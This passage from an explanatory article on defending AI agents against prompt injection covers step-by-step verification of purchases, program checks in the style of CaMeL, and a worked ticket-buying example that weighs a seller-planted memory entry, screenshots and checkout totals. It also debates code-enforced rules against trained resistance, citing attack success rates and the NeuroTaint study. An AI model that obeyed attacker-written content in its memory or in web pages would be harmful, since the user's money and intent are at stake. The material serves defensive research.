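5. **Let ordinary code compare and act at once.** If the service can enforce the user's limit, send the limit with the request.
6. **Confirm the effect.** Read the result from the authoritative source and compare it with what the user asked for. If the request timed out, do this before trying again.

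Step 4 catches changes on the server, which pre-execution validation of the page can't detect. Step 1 is the weakest, because the software can't check a value that nobody listed. For common actions such as payments, a developer can write the list in advance instead of leaving it to the model.

Step 3 shouldn't ask the user too many questions. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), defence systems often ask a person for approval when an action breaks a policy. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to *confirmation fatigue*, in which people approve without reading.

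Software can also make sure that a plan includes step 6. CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it has no natural way to require something afterwards. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their rules can include duties such as:

Always(purchase ⇒ Eventually(confirmation))

If some path through the program buys a ticket without confirming it, the software returns that path to the model, which can then add the missing step. The check is deliberately cautious about loops and may reject some safe programs. It shows only that the program contains a confirmation step, so the comparison with the user's request still has to happen after the purchase.

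### Buying the ticket

The user will pay at most $600 in total. At 14:03:20, the agent is ready to buy and has the first three pieces of evidence in the table. The software then opens the checkout and gets the fourth.

| Evidence | Trusted enough? | Recent enough? | Covers enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from three weeks ago: "Fare $500, fee included" | No, a seller wrote it | No | No, it applied to signed-out visitors in another country |
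| Screenshot from 14:02:10: fare $500 | Probably, if the price is the site's own | No | No, it ends above the list of fees |
| The site's list of fees, read at 14:03:00: fee $45 | Yes | Yes, if fees rarely change | Yes for the fee, but it has no fare |
| Checkout total from the booking system, read at 14:03:21: $565 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for this account and flight |

An integrity check alone would reject the memory but could accept the $500 fare in the 70-second-old screenshot. If fares change every 10 minutes on average, this one has an 11% chance of having changed. In the example, the checkout total is $20 higher than the $545 the agent expected, which shows that the fare has changed.

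Since $565 is below the $600 limit, ordinary code buys the ticket at once. It sends the limit and a unique ID that prevents a second charge. The agent then reads the booking and checks that it shows one ticket for the right passenger, flight and date at $565.

If the checkout total had been $645, the code would have stopped and the agent would have told the user. If the total was $565 but the booking shows $645, the service raised the price at the last moment and ignored the limit. The agent would learn this from the confirmation, too late to prevent the purchase, but the user may still be able to cancel.

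### Can a model learn to weigh its sources?

Many security researchers want software to enforce the rules. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) called CaMeL an important advance when it appeared. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution to prompt injection in the previous two and a half years.

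The main argument for having code apply the rules is that a model weighs sources by reading text, and the attacker writes some of that text. Putting the rules in the prompt doesn't solve this because, according to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), attackers manipulate how the agent interprets those rules. Code applies a rule the same way however persuasive the text is.

The case for training models to resist attacks is that models have improved a lot and fixed rules block useful work. About 2% of attackers who get 15 attempts now succeed against the best models, while strict labels can stop an agent from finishing half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Fixed rules also can't take content into account. If a user wants a hotel with friendly staff, the best evidence is reviews by strangers, which are all untrusted.

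The NeuroTaint study has evidence for both sides. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the small gpt-4.1-mini, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before the harmful action. Some harmful flows still got through, however. The drop doesn't measure how many attacks the model stopped, because recall also falls when NeuroTaint misses an influence.

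Models did better as reviewers, after software had traced the source for them. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged and decided which to block. Together, they caught 89.5% of the harmful scenarios and raised no false alarms.

Training alone can't solve the problem of forged fields, because the text may not show which author's name is real. Software can supply the real name from its own record, and a trained model can then use that record to decide how much weight to give a hotel review. For a payment, a company can state in advance which sources may supply the account number, so code can decide whether to accept it.
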